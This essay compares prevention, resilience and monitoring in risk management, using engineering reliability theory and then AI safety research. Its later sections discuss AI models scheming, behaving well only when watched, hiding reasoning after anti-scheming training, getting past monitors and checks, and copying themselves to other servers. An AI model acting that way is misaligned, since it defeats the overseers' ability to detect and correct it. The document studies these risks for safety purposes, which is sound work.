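People can prevent a danger only if they know what the harm will be, how likely it is and how to stop it without making things worse. Wildavsky (1979) adds in *Trial Without Error*, a letter written after the Three Mile Island accident, that the harms that might occur are endless compared with those that have occurred. Anyone trying to prove that no harm will follow must rule out one hypothetical danger after another.

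Clark (1980), in *Witches, Floods, and Wonder Drugs*, compares this search to the European witch hunts, in which no evidence could show that a suspect was innocent. If a chemical passes a test at parts per billion, investigators can always test it again at parts per trillion, so the search ends only when they find something or run out of money. Clark exaggerates, because a clean test can put an upper limit on a particular risk, and a regulator can decide beforehand what limit is low enough, although the number of different harms someone could look for is unlimited.

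Wildavsky then argues that prevention uses up resources. Money spent on dangers that never appear is not available for those that do, and Wildavsky thinks that wealth protects people, since people in richer societies live longer. Wildavsky and Wildavsky cite a calculation that, for a 45-year-old man in manufacturing, a 15% rise in income reduces risk about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. On this view, an expensive regulation can cause more deaths than it prevents. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Risks in the Modern World* attributes to Wildavsky the minimum test that rules must save more people than they kill.

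The last step in the argument is that trial and error builds a general ability to cope. Early models of a machine are rarely reliable, and engineers improve them by finding out what goes wrong. If people attempt less, they make fewer mistakes to learn from and leave more faults uncorrected. Experience also gives them resources, including knowledge, wealth, communications and competent organisations, that help against dangers nobody predicted. Wildavsky uses the term "trial without error" for the opposite policy, which allows nothing new until someone can guarantee that it is safe, and writes that the steam engine would never have been allowed under it.

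*Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990) describes the three principles behind the book. The principle of uncertainty is that nobody can be sure what an action will lead to. The axiom of connectedness is that the same things do both good and harm, so people cannot remove the harm without losing some of the good. The rule of sacrifice is that a system stays stable only if its parts take risks and sometimes fail. For example, a market economy can adapt because individual firms go bankrupt.

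According to Short, Wildavsky prefers anticipation when people can predict a change well and know what to do about it. If either condition fails, he wants more resilience and less anticipation. The 1979 letter describes the choice as a balance. It recommends guarding in advance against only the most likely or most dangerous evils, because leaving everything to resilience would overwhelm people's ability to respond. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) say that a society in which the slightest error could cause catastrophe would need to anticipate the difficulties from which it could not recover, but they worry that it would exhaust itself preparing for evils that never came.

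Much of this argument applies to detection as well as prevention, because someone who builds a monitor usually has to predict what it should look for. Prevention in the wide sense often needs less prediction, since a plant that holds a kilogram of poison instead of a tonne is safer whatever causes the leak. Wildavsky himself advised relying on a variety of energy sources, so that no single failure would be disastrous, and limiting nuclear power if it ever looked like dominating the industry. He calls this resilience, but it is also prevention, because it limits the size of a future harm without identifying its cause. His objection is strongest against measures that target one speculative danger or are so expensive that they leave little for other purposes.

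Katzman (1988), reviewing Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety*, agrees that rich societies are much safer than poor ones, but doubts that a little more wealth always makes a rich society safer. People in Utah, for example, lived much longer than people in Nevada, though Nevada was richer. If Katzman is right, a costly regulation in a rich country may cause fewer deaths than Wildavsky's argument suggests.

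Short also questions the inference that, because life has become safer while new hazards kept appearing, new technology must do more good than harm. Many of those hazards were old but newly discovered, and governments helped to make life safer by monitoring public health. Short adds that Wildavsky relies too much on experience and too little on theory. The history of CFCs supports this criticism, because decades of use had not revealed their danger to ozone before two chemists deduced it.

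Fairness is also a concern. Short notes that Wildavsky deliberately adds up benefits and harms across a whole society and says little about who receives them. The people who learn from an accident are often not the people it injures. Wildavsky also thought personal injury law had become too preventive, but Katzman points out that compensation is itself a form of resilience because it spreads the cost of accidents, and that it may make people more willing to accept new technology.

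### Disasters with no survivors

Trial and error works only if people survive to learn from their errors. Suppose an accident does 50 units of damage, but what people learn from it saves 5 units in each of the next 20 years. The savings total 100 units, so the society ends up 50 units better off. If the accident kills everyone, there are no savings because nobody is left to use the lesson.

Bostrom argued in 2002 that people must foresee existential risks and be willing to pay for prevention. He defines these as risks that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. People learned to manage fires, epidemics and industrial accidents by living through many of them, but nobody could learn from an existential disaster in this way.

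His first man-made example is the test of the first atomic bomb, which some people feared might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know this was impossible, but at the time people had to take the risk into account. Nobody could have stopped the reaction once it began, so watching the explosion would have been useless as a safeguard, and people had to rely on theory before the test.

Wildavsky's rule of sacrifice supports Bostrom here. It lets parts fail for the sake of the whole, so it gives no reason to accept a trial that could destroy the whole. Wildavsky and Weiner had also made an exception for difficulties from which nobody could recover. The remaining disagreement is about which dangers belong in that category, and whether anyone can identify them without spending heavily on imaginary ones.

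Steve Fuller, in an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, thinks the category may be empty. He argues that humans are not powerful enough to build a weapon that would kill everyone, and not so weak that they could not recover from their mistakes. History cannot settle this, because 81 years with nuclear weapons and no extinction is too short a record. By the 3/*n* rule, it rules out, with 95% confidence, only annual probabilities above about 3.7%, assuming every year carries the same risk. Even that limit is probably too low, because nobody would have been left to record an extinction.

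Bostrom's conclusion also poses a difficulty, because it requires foresight where experience is least able to provide it. He admits that some of the worst dangers may be ones nobody has imagined. People can respond by avoiding irreversible steps on a global scale, but the worst-case rule would do little to identify those steps, because almost any new technology might conceivably end in disaster. Gardiner's requirement that a threat be realistic matters most here.

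Baum thinks people have exaggerated the difference between managing risks (making losses less likely or smaller) and building resilience. Some writers prefer resilience for threats that are unknown or hard to quantify, because they think risk analysis needs numbers. Baum finds the two about equally suitable for such threats, because each needs some information and people nearly always have a little. A single measure can also do both. Quarantining ships in Venice, for example, reduced the chance of infection and helped the city keep functioning during the plague.

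Baum makes exceptions for an AI and an extraterrestrial civilisation, because each would be too powerful for resilience to achieve much. He considers the AI more probable because people are working on building one. This comparison is very rough, but it is enough to rank the two threats. It also partly answers Wildavsky's complaint that the list of possible evils has no end, since people may have good reason to deal with one danger before another even when they cannot assign a probability to either.

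## Combining design and monitoring

A company that cannot tell whether a design change or a monitor will work better may pay for both. In the earlier cost comparison, using both left an expected loss of $700, against $1,000 for prevention alone, but this assumed that the two worked independently. If the monitor misses the same faults that the design change fails to prevent, the loss stays at $1,000 despite the money spent on the monitor.

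### Why failure rates do not simply multiply

Suppose two safeguards each fail on 1% of demands, the occasions when they have to act. They will probably fail together on more than 1 demand in 10,000, the figure obtained by multiplying the two rates. Some demands are harder than others, so when one safeguard fails, the demand is probably a hard one, and the other safeguard is more likely to fail too.

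For example, suppose that 90% of demands are easy and neither safeguard ever fails on them, while each fails on 10% of the remaining, hard demands. Each still fails on 1% of demands overall. But even if their failures on any particular hard demand are independent, both fail on 10% × 10% × 10% of demands, or 1 in 1,000.

Littlewood and Miller gave a general formula in 1989, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. They considered pairs of programs, each written by a particular method. Let *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ be the chances that programs written by the two methods fail on a given demand, and let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the averages of these chances over all demands. Then

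P(both fail) = *p*₁*p*₂ + Cov(*θ*₁, *θ*₂).

The covariance, Cov, is positive if demands that are hard for one program tend to be hard for the other. In the example it is 0.0009, nine times the product. The table shows how the result changes if 10% of demands are still hard for each safeguard, but not necessarily the same 10%.

| Demands that are hard for both | Covariance | Both safeguards fail |
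|---|---|---|
| 10% (complete overlap) | 0.0009 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1% (the overlap expected by chance) | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| None | −0.0001 | Never |

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modeling software design diversity*, explain that two teams using the same method have the same *θ*, so the covariance becomes a variance and can't be negative. Their programs will therefore tend to fail together even if the teams never communicate. Using different methods should help, and could in principle make the covariance negative, but Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance for a real system. One method may also be worse than the other, and the pair can then be less reliable than two programs written using the better method.

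A second safeguard usually still adds some protection. In Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 programs, groups of three that decided by majority vote were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. But some groups were less reliable than some single programs, so the average is a poor predictor of any particular system's reliability.

### A channel that may be perfect

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes a case where multiplication is valid. The work grew out of the Sizewell B nuclear power station, where two protection channels can each shut down the reactor. One runs about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to plausibly claim it has no faults, but testers can measure its probability of failure on demand, *a*. The other is hard-wired and much simpler, and may have no design faults.

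Littlewood and Rushby use the probability, *q*, that the simple channel is imperfect, rather than how often it fails. A channel is imperfect if there is at least one demand on which it would fail. Their argument has four steps.

1. The system fails on a demand only if both channels fail.
2. A perfect channel never fails, so the system can fail only if the complex channel fails and the simple channel is imperfect.
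3. An imperfect channel may still work on most demands, but the calculation assumes the worst, that it fails whenever the complex channel does.
4. The simple channel is either perfect or not, whichever demand arrives. If *a* is known, learning that the simple channel is imperfect therefore does not change the chance that the complex channel fails on this demand.

The probability that the system fails is therefore at most *aq*. If the complex channel fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 1% chance that the simple channel is imperfect, this is

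10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵.

By the 3/*n* rule, testers would need about 300,000 demands without a failure to demonstrate a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ directly. They need only about 3,000 to demonstrate the complex channel's 10⁻³, and the rest of the claim depends on evidence, such as a formal proof, that the simple channel is perfect.

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, use two urns to explain why the two probabilities can be multiplied. One urn holds all possible demands, with black balls for those that defeat the complex channel. The other holds all the versions of the simple channel that its developers might have produced, with black balls for the imperfect ones. Drawing a black ball from one urn does not make drawing one from the other more likely. Two ordinary failure rates cannot be multiplied this way, because the same demand tests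 both channels.

This result depends on a strong claim. If engineers knew that the simple channel failed once in a million demands, it would certainly be imperfect, so *q* would be 1 and the bound would be no better than the complex channel's own 10⁻³. Zhao and colleagues therefore also consider a "quasi-perfect" channel, whose probability of failure on demand is below some tiny number *ε*. If *q* is now the probability that the channel is not quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

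*ε*(1 − *q*) + *aq*.

With *ε* at one in a million and the other numbers unchanged, this is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Quasi-perfection is also easier to support with tests. A long record without failures fits a nearly perfect channel as well as a perfect one, so under conservative Bayesian inference even an endless record without failures may not raise confidence in perfection.

### Doubt about the two numbers

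Nobody knows *a* and *q* exactly, and the same mistake could raise both. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the engineers misunderstood what the reactor needs. If they did, *a* is 10⁻² and *q* is 10⁻¹, and otherwise both are practically zero. On average *a* is 10⁻³ and *q* is 10⁻², as before. But the average of *aq* is 10% of 10⁻³, or 10⁻⁴, which is ten times the product of the averages.

Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a probability, *C*, that some shared mistake defeats both channels. The bound is then

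*C* + (1 − *C*)*aq*.

They suggest 10⁻⁵ for *C*, a limit that Britain recommends for claims about common causes of failure in civil nuclear systems, which brings the total to about 2 × 10⁻⁵. In *On the reliability of Monitored Systems*, Rushby does the same calculation with *q* at 10⁻³ and gets about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, so making imperfection ten times less likely cuts the total by less than half. Engineers would then do better to check the requirements and sensors that the channels share.

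*Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) makes no assumption about how an assessor's doubts are connected. One of its rules is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% sure that *a* is below 10⁻⁵, and 95% sure that *q* is below 10⁻², can be 90% sure that the system's probability of failure is below 10⁻⁷. Yet the average probability of failure could be about 5%, because the assessor has not ruled out a 5% chance that both claims are badly wrong together. If the assessor is also certain that *a* is no more than 10⁻³ and *q* no more than 10⁻¹, the average is at most about 10⁻⁵. Ruling out very bad values therefore lowers the average much more here than making the original claims more ambitious would.

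Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, finds that the pessimistic assumption in step 3 is cautious until a failure is seen, but may become optimistic afterwards. The assumption is that an imperfect simple channel would fail whenever the complex one did. If the complex channel fails in a test and the simple one works, it follows that the simple channel is perfect and the system will never fail. One test is too little evidence for that conclusion, so an assessor has to revise the assumption once a channel has failed.

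### Monitors that act when they should not

Either channel at Sizewell B can also shut down the reactor unnecessarily, so adding a channel adds false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby extend their analysis to aircraft, where a simple monitor checks a complex system and raises an alarm if something looks wrong.

Suppose a system fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, at a cost of $10 million, so the expected loss is $1,000 an hour. A monitor with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect at catching these failures reduces that to at most $1. But suppose there is also a 1% chance that the monitor has a fault that makes it raise a false alarm every 100 hours. The expected rate of false alarms is then one in 10,000 hours. If each costs $1,000 to deal with, they add only 10 cents an hour. If each could cause a $10 million accident, they add $1,000 an hour and cancel the entire benefit. (This leaves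 out failures of any equipment that the monitor and the system share.)

A dangerous false alarm occurred on American Airlines Flight 903 in May 1997. While the pilots were trying to recover from a series of stalls, the Airbus A300 rolled faster than 40 degrees a second. A monitor treated any reading that high as faulty data and triggered an automatic reset, which temporarily blanked the main instrument displays. The monitor worked as specified, but its designers had not allowed for an aircraft that really was rolling that fast.

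Efforts to avoid false alarms can make a monitor less independent. In February 2005 two engines stopped on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The crew landed safely at Amsterdam. Both of the computers that controlled the fuel pumps had faults, and the one in charge could not send its commands. A separate unit measured fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its low-fuel signal unless both control computers had failed completely, so the warning depended on the equipment it was supposed to check. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably did this to prevent false alarms, since the control computers had better data.

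Littlewood and Rushby recommend monitoring the conditions that make the whole aircraft safe, such as a sensible distribution of fuel between the tanks, rather than whether each component meets its specification. A component can follow a mistaken specification perfectly. They add that such a monitor is redundant if the engineers' argument for the aircraft's safety is sound, and that its purpose is to protect people in case the argument is wrong.

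### When the safety argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how much this possibility can matter. Suppose a report calculates that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of causing a catastrophe. That is really the chance of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the total probability is

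P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*)P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*)P(not *A*).

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is unsound, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe if it is. The total is then about

10⁻⁹ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶,

a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong, so a smaller calculated figure would hardly help. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that a black hole made by the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would cause a disaster. Putting 10⁻⁴⁰ into the formula instead of 10⁻⁹ still gives a total of 10⁻⁶.

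A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious error is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Physicists make serious errors too. In 1954 the American nuclear test Castle Bravo released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because its designers had left out a reaction involving lithium-7. A safety report for an earlier particle accelerator in New York State relied on the fact that natural collisions in space had not destroyed the Earth or the Moon. The accelerator had run for five years before two researchers noticed that people could only observe a planet that had survived.

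However, a flawed argument can still have a correct conclusion. When the researchers corrected the accelerator's safety argument, they still found a risk below one in a trillion a year. The hardest number to estimate is P(*X* | not *A*), and Ord and colleagues accept that people have very little idea what it is for the Large Hadron Collider.

*Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* suggests starting from what someone would have believed without the argument. If a model rates a candidate almost certain to win an election, finding a flaw in the model is a reason to move back towards even odds. But a ticket in a lottery with a billion players has a one in a billion chance of winning before anyone builds a model, so a flaw in the model is no reason to raise that figure. By the same reasoning, doubt about a safety argument matters most for things that would look dangerous without it,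 such as a tank of poison gas.

Ord and colleagues also apply their reasoning to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should accept the report's estimate of one in a billion, the overall estimate is still about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the report's figure.

### Checking a design's assumptions

A design that lowers risk without finding the fault also depends on an argument that it works. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 10⁻⁹ if the argument is sound and 1 in 10 if it is unsound, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is unsound. The total risk is then about 10⁻⁴.

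| Change | Total risk |
|---|---|
| None | 10⁻⁴ |
| Make the design ten times safer, according to the same argument | 10⁻⁴ |
| Add a monitor that averts 90% of disasters if the argument is unsound | 10⁻⁵ |
| Add a monitor that averts only 5% of them, because it relies on the same assumptions | 9.5 × 10⁻⁵ |

The 1977 crash of a Dan-Air Boeing 707 shows how a check can depend on the same assumption as the design. The inspections could not find partial cracks, which was acceptable only if the tailplane was fail-safe, as Boeing assumed. That assumption was false, so both the design and the inspections failed.

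A monitor can test a safety argument without detecting the disaster itself. Ord and colleagues recommend checking the argument's predictions about smaller, more common accidents. Suppose a plant's safety case predicts one minor leak every ten years, and instruments record three in the first year. If the prediction were right, the chance of seeing three or more would be about 1 in 6,500. Engineers would then have good reason to doubt the rest of the safety case, even if they had no idea what might cause a major leak. Monitoring can therefore help against hidden faults, provided that the mistaken assumption also leads to wrong predictions about something people can observe.

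Monitoring cannot help if a disaster would begin without warning and nobody could stop it, but a second argument for safety may. The main safety study for the Large Hadron Collider argued that black holes would evaporate. If they did not, it argued, they would be unable to lose their electric charge, and similar ones made naturally would be trapped in the Earth or in stars. Even if both claims were wrong, the long lives of dense stars ruled out black holes that could consume the Earth quickly. If one argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound and an independent one has a 1 in 100 chance, the chance that both are unsound is 1 in 100,000. But arguments can share mistakes just as programs do, so multiplying these chances is also justified only if there is reason to think the arguments rest on different assumptions.

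### Do AI alignment techniques fail together?

AI developers increasingly describe their safety work as defence in depth, which means using several layers of protection in case some fail. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that if ten techniques each have a 10% chance of failing and their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is only one in ten billion. If the techniques always failed together, that chance would be 10%.

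Dung and Mai compare seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended. They ask which of seven conditions could make each technique fail:

- developers are unwilling to pay what the technique costs, including any loss of performance;
- AI capabilities become extreme or increase in sudden jumps;
- models learn early in training to pretend that they share their developers' aims;
- AI systems collude with each other;
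- training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely;
- judging an answer is not much easier than producing it;
- models apply what they learned in alignment training in dangerous ways when they meet new situations.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the ones they prefer | 5 |
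| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | An AI rates the answers using written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5 or 6 |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | Developers build an AI that explains and answers questions but has no goals of its own | 1 to 3 |
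| Iterated amplification | A person divides hard tasks among weaker AIs, then uses the results to train a stronger one | 2 to 4 |

The ranges cover cases that Dung and Mai leave open, and a few where their text and their summary table disagree.

The three techniques at the top of the table are the cheapest and fit current training methods, but they share five of the seven failure conditions, so using all three adds much less protection than one might expect from three techniques. Debate and representation engineering are a more promising pair, because dangerous generalisation is the only condition that clearly defeats both. Debate might expose a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims, while representation engineering doesn't depend on a human judge. But nobody has shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose model. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have few weaknesses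 in common with the cheap techniques, but Dung and Mai expect both to be so costly that companies probably won't adopt them.

These counts cannot be used directly in Littlewood and Miller's formula, because the table includes any condition that gives a technique a "non-negligible chance" of failing, which could mean 5% or 95%. Suppose there is a 20% chance that models learn to deceive, that each of three techniques then has an independent 50% chance of failing, and that none fails otherwise. Each technique has a 10% chance of failing overall, and all three fail together with a probability of 2.5%. That is 25 times the 0.1% expected if they were fully independent, but only a quarter of the 10% expected if they always failed together. Several layers can therefore be considerably safer than one even if they share a weakness.

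Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory. It rests on their reading of the literature rather than new experiments, and they don't claim to cover every technique or failure mode. They also leave out monitoring and safety evaluations, which they consider promising additional layers because these methods work so differently from training. Their analysis therefore doesn't show whether a model that deceived its trainers would also get past a monitor.

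## Hidden misalignment in AI: which should come first

A scheming model has a reason to behave well whenever it predicts that bad behaviour would get it retrained or withdrawn. It would therefore probably behave best during testing.

Some researchers want better ways to detect scheming before anyone tries to train it away. Others would put most of the effort into training, or into building a kind of AI that has no aims of its own to conceal.

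### Hobbhahn's case for detection

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for scheming, argued in 2025 that developers who cannot do both should put detection first. Detection means tests that tempt a model to break rules covertly, monitoring of what it writes and does in use, and stored logs that researchers can search again when they have a better method. Prevention includes training a model not to scheme. It also includes tighter computer security, which lowers the risk even if nobody learns that a model tried something. Hobbhahn guesses that at least half of the useful measures serve both purposes, and thinks developers should simply adopt those.

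One reason for this order is the value of early information. Hobbhahn thought that models up to OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, could do little harm even if they schemed, but that researchers would learn which pressures lead a model to scheme by catching them. As models become more dangerous, the priority shifts from gaining information toward reducing harm.

The other main reason to develop detection first is that training against scheming could teach a model to hide it. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Hobbhahn expected that models up to o3 could not follow a complicated plan without revealing it there. If developers trained such a model against scheming before they had good detectors, they could not tell whether it had stopped scheming or had only stopped writing about it. They would also need good detectors later to check whether any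 preventive training had worked.

Hobbhahn argues that a model with a 20% chance of being a hidden schemer and an 80% chance of not scheming is probably worse than one that certainly schemes but does so visibly. He limits this claim to the capabilities models had at the time, which raises the question of how much harm models would have to be capable of before the visible schemer became the worse one.

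Suppose that using either model brings a benefit of 10, and that scheming would do damage *D* if nobody stopped it. When people know that a model schemes, they can prevent 60% of the damage, and studying the model is worth 1. When the scheming is hidden, they prevent only 5%. The expected damage is then 0.4*D* from the known schemer and 0.2 × 0.95 × *D* = 0.19*D* from the uncertain model, which has a 20% chance of scheming. The table shows the net value of each choice.

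| Damage *D* | Known schemer, used | Known schemer, shelved | Uncertain model, used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.2 | 1 | 9.6 |
| 20 | 3 | 1 | 6.2 |
| 100 | −29 | 1 | −9 |

The known schemer is better while *D* is below about 4.8, because what researchers learn from it outweighs the extra damage. Above that, the uncertain model is better. The comparison reverses again when *D* passes about 47, but only if the developers respond to what they know by shelving the schemer. If they would use it anyway, it is by far the worst choice in the table. (If people could stop more than 81% of the damage from a visible schemer, it would be better at every level of harm.)

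The developers could also shelve the model they are unsure about, and when *D* is 100 they should. But a company is presumably less likely to give up a valuable product over a 20% suspicion than over proof. Hobbhahn is not confident that even proof would be enough. If someone caught an AI trying to copy itself to another server, he expects that people would be alarmed for a week and then mostly carry on. If he is right, detection would do little good when the stakes were highest.

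Hobbhahn's premises about current models are also out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, rates the model's hacking ability as "Critical". With the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. It can also do much more than earlier models without writing out any reasoning. Anthropic also raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in 2026, citing uncertainty after incidents in tests of hacking ability. So *D* has grown since 2025, which strengthens the case for prevention, while the signs that Hobbhahn wanted researchers to study are becoming harder to read.

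Scheming is also only one kind of misalignment. A reader of Hobbhahn's argument pointed out that an AI might honestly confuse what is good for people with what wins their approval, and a detector of scheming would miss this. Training an AI to have the right aims would also prevent much scheming, but an AI that doesn't scheme can still have the wrong aims.

### Locks and alarms

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, also ranks detection above prevention in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), but for different reasons. He recalls a former colleague, Butler Lampson, saying that a house's alarm, not its lock, keeps burglars out. Barak mostly uses "prevention" to mean training a model to refuse harmful requests. Someone serious about building a biological weapon will not give up after a refusal, so Barak wants developers to notice such people and stop them.

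Barak contrasts the "refusal game", where an attacker needs to succeed only once, with the "detection game", where the attacker must avoid detection on every query. If a model refuses 99% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 300 times has about a 95% chance of getting at least one answer. A monitor that flags only 5% of harmful requests has about the same chance of flagging someone who sends 60. A weak detector can therefore protect better than strong refusals if the attacker needs many queries and cannot keep opening new accounts.

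A monitor can also be more sensitive than a refusal rule, because a mistaken flag does not stop an innocent user from getting an answer. Barak says the cost of mistaken flags depends on how much investigation a company will pay for. That cost could be high, since a false alarm rate of 0.1% on a billion daily queries produces a million flags a day. He accepts that monitoring may need more computing power than answering the queries, and that it conflicts with privacy.

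Lampson's remark is about deterrence, which is separate from catching an intruder in time. Suppose a burglar would gain 1 from a successful break-in and lose 9 if caught. Breaking in is worthwhile only if

(1 − *d*) × 1 > *d* × 9,

that is, if the alarm's sensitivity *d* is below 10%. An alarm that catches one burglar in five is thus enough to keep this burglar away, although it would miss most of the burglars who came. But the burglar has to know about the alarm and mind the penalty, and someone has to be able to impose it afterwards. A cracked hull cannot be deterred at all.

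Whether an AI system could be deterred depends on what it is trying to achieve, which its developers don't know. An AI that expected to end up beyond anyone's control would have no penalty to fear. The advantage of having many queries to monitor may also disappear, because a scheming AI that waits for one good opportunity gives the monitor only one chance to catch it.

Deterring an AI also makes it harder to test. A deterred model behaves well because it believes someone is watching, so its good behaviour under observation doesn't show what it would do otherwise. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) of OpenAI make a closely related point in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. A model whose good behaviour depends on expecting to be monitored may misbehave in use if it concludes, rightly or wrongly, that nobody is monitoring it. Their example is a model handling sensitive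 data that infers its actions are less likely to be logged.

Readers objected that nearly all of Barak's examples concern people misusing AI. One of them considered misuse a tiny fraction of the risk from powerful systems, but still agreed that detection mattered more, because catching a scheming AI in the act could change what companies and governments do. Barak replied that he had chosen examples that already exist but the idea applies more widely, since some detection will always be necessary if even a small share of AI systems are misaligned. That is a good reason to have detectors, but it doesn't show that they should come before prevention.

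### Catching misalignment and training again

In Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), AI safety researcher Sam Bowman proposes using detection to improve training. Developers would train a model as well as they could, then examine it with many methods, such as studying its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If they saw a warning sign, they would look for the cause, return to an earlier stage of training and try again. Once a model passed, they would release it and keep monitoring it. Bowman thinks this could work for early systems with roughly human-level expertise, even if nobody can reliably predict which training methods will produce an aligned model.

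Bowman admits that each round selects for models that get past the checks. A simple calculation shows how serious this might be. Suppose each attempt produces an aligned model with probability *g*, and that the checks pass every aligned model and catch 95% of misaligned ones. If developers repeat the process until a model passes, the probability that this model is misaligned is

0.05(1 − *g*) / [*g* + 0.05(1 − *g*)].

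With *g* at 90%, this is about 0.6%. With *g* at 10%, it is 31%, and developers would need about seven attempts on average to get a pass. The formula doesn't include the number of attempts, so in this simple calculation, repeating the process does no harm in itself. But a long run of failures is evidence that *g* is low, and therefore that the model that finally passes is more likely to be misaligned.

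In practice, the checks may also become less reliable, because developers use the results to choose each change to training. A change that only hides a fault is as likely to pass as one that fixes it, as in the earlier example of screening and repair. Bowman therefore wants developers to treat the cause of a warning sign instead of its first symptom. He thinks a full set of excellent checks might stay reliable through thousands of rounds of changes, while a developer with only two or three checks could be misled by chance after a handful. These figures are his judgement, and nobody has measured them.

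Bowman is confident that detection is possible partly because researchers had found almost no naturally occurring misalignment that thorough testing before release clearly could not have caught. However, if such cases existed, nobody would have found them, so the record would look much the same. He also proposes that a separate team deliberately build misaligned models to get past the checks. This test is more informative because the team knows the fault is there, but he notes that a failure to beat the checks is only indirect evidence, because the range of possible misaligned models is so large.

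He expects the approach to start failing with systems that reason much better than people. Existing training methods would be less likely to work on them, and the systems might get past the checks in ways no human tester had thought of. He hopes that by then earlier AI systems will be doing much of the safety research. That depends on those systems being aligned, which the same checks would have had to establish.

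Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train a model that does what its developers intend, using AI to help people supervise tasks they cannot easily judge. The second is to monitor the model and restrict what it can access, which limits the harm if training has failed. Shah and colleagues caution that developers may want to avoid using the monitor's verdicts in training, since this could lead a model to hide bad behaviour instead of dropping it. A developer who followed this advice would give up some improvement in training to keep the monitor informative.

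Shah and colleagues accept that severe harms call for precaution, because developers must prepare before there is clear evidence that AI has the abilities to cause them. But their plan also relies on AI improving without large sudden jumps, so that developers can discover mistaken assumptions while systems are still weak enough for the mistakes to be survivable. They leave new risks from superintelligence to future work. Even if progress is gradual, weak systems may not fail in the same ways as strong ones. This uncertainty also limits the comparison with the *Titan*.

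### An AI with no aims to hide

Supporters of "safe by design" AI would rather not build systems that could scheme. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a safe-by-design system called "Scientist AI", which Dung and Mai later included in their comparison of techniques. One part of it would form theories to explain what people have observed and give each theory a probability. The other would use those theories to answer questions, also with probabilities. Bengio and colleagues intend the system to have no goals and take no actions of its own, and to learn by explaining data instead of by pleasing people.

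This is inherent safety in Kletz's sense. A system with no goals has no reason to deceive its testers, so developers would not have to detect deception. Bengio and colleagues also suggest using the Scientist AI as a guardrail for ordinary AI agents. It would estimate the probability that an agent's next action causes harm, and the guardrail would block the action if the estimate was too high. In that role, it is a detector with an automatic response, so it would need to recognise the harm in time.

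The proposal to train a powerful system purely to explain and predict, and to use it as a guardrail, depends on several unproven assumptions. The training must not give the system goals as a side effect. The system must estimate probabilities well enough with a realistic amount of computing power, including in unfamiliar situations, where a guardrail matters most. It must also interpret questions about "harm" as people mean them. Even if these assumptions hold, somebody could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answers.

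The first assumption is the most important, because if it is false, the developers must search for hidden aims again. They would then need either a convincing theoretical argument or a way to examine the system's internal workings. Shah and colleagues also think that powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, and doubt that approaches with strong theoretical guarantees will be ready in time. They therefore favour methods that developers can add quickly to current training. This is a reasonable choice for a company that will build such systems anyway, but it does not show that building them on that schedule is safe.

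### Training against covert behaviour

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research tested preventive training on two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini. They taught the models written rules against covert actions, defined as deliberately withholding or distorting relevant information, and trained them to reason about the rules before acting. In 26 kinds of test that differed from the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

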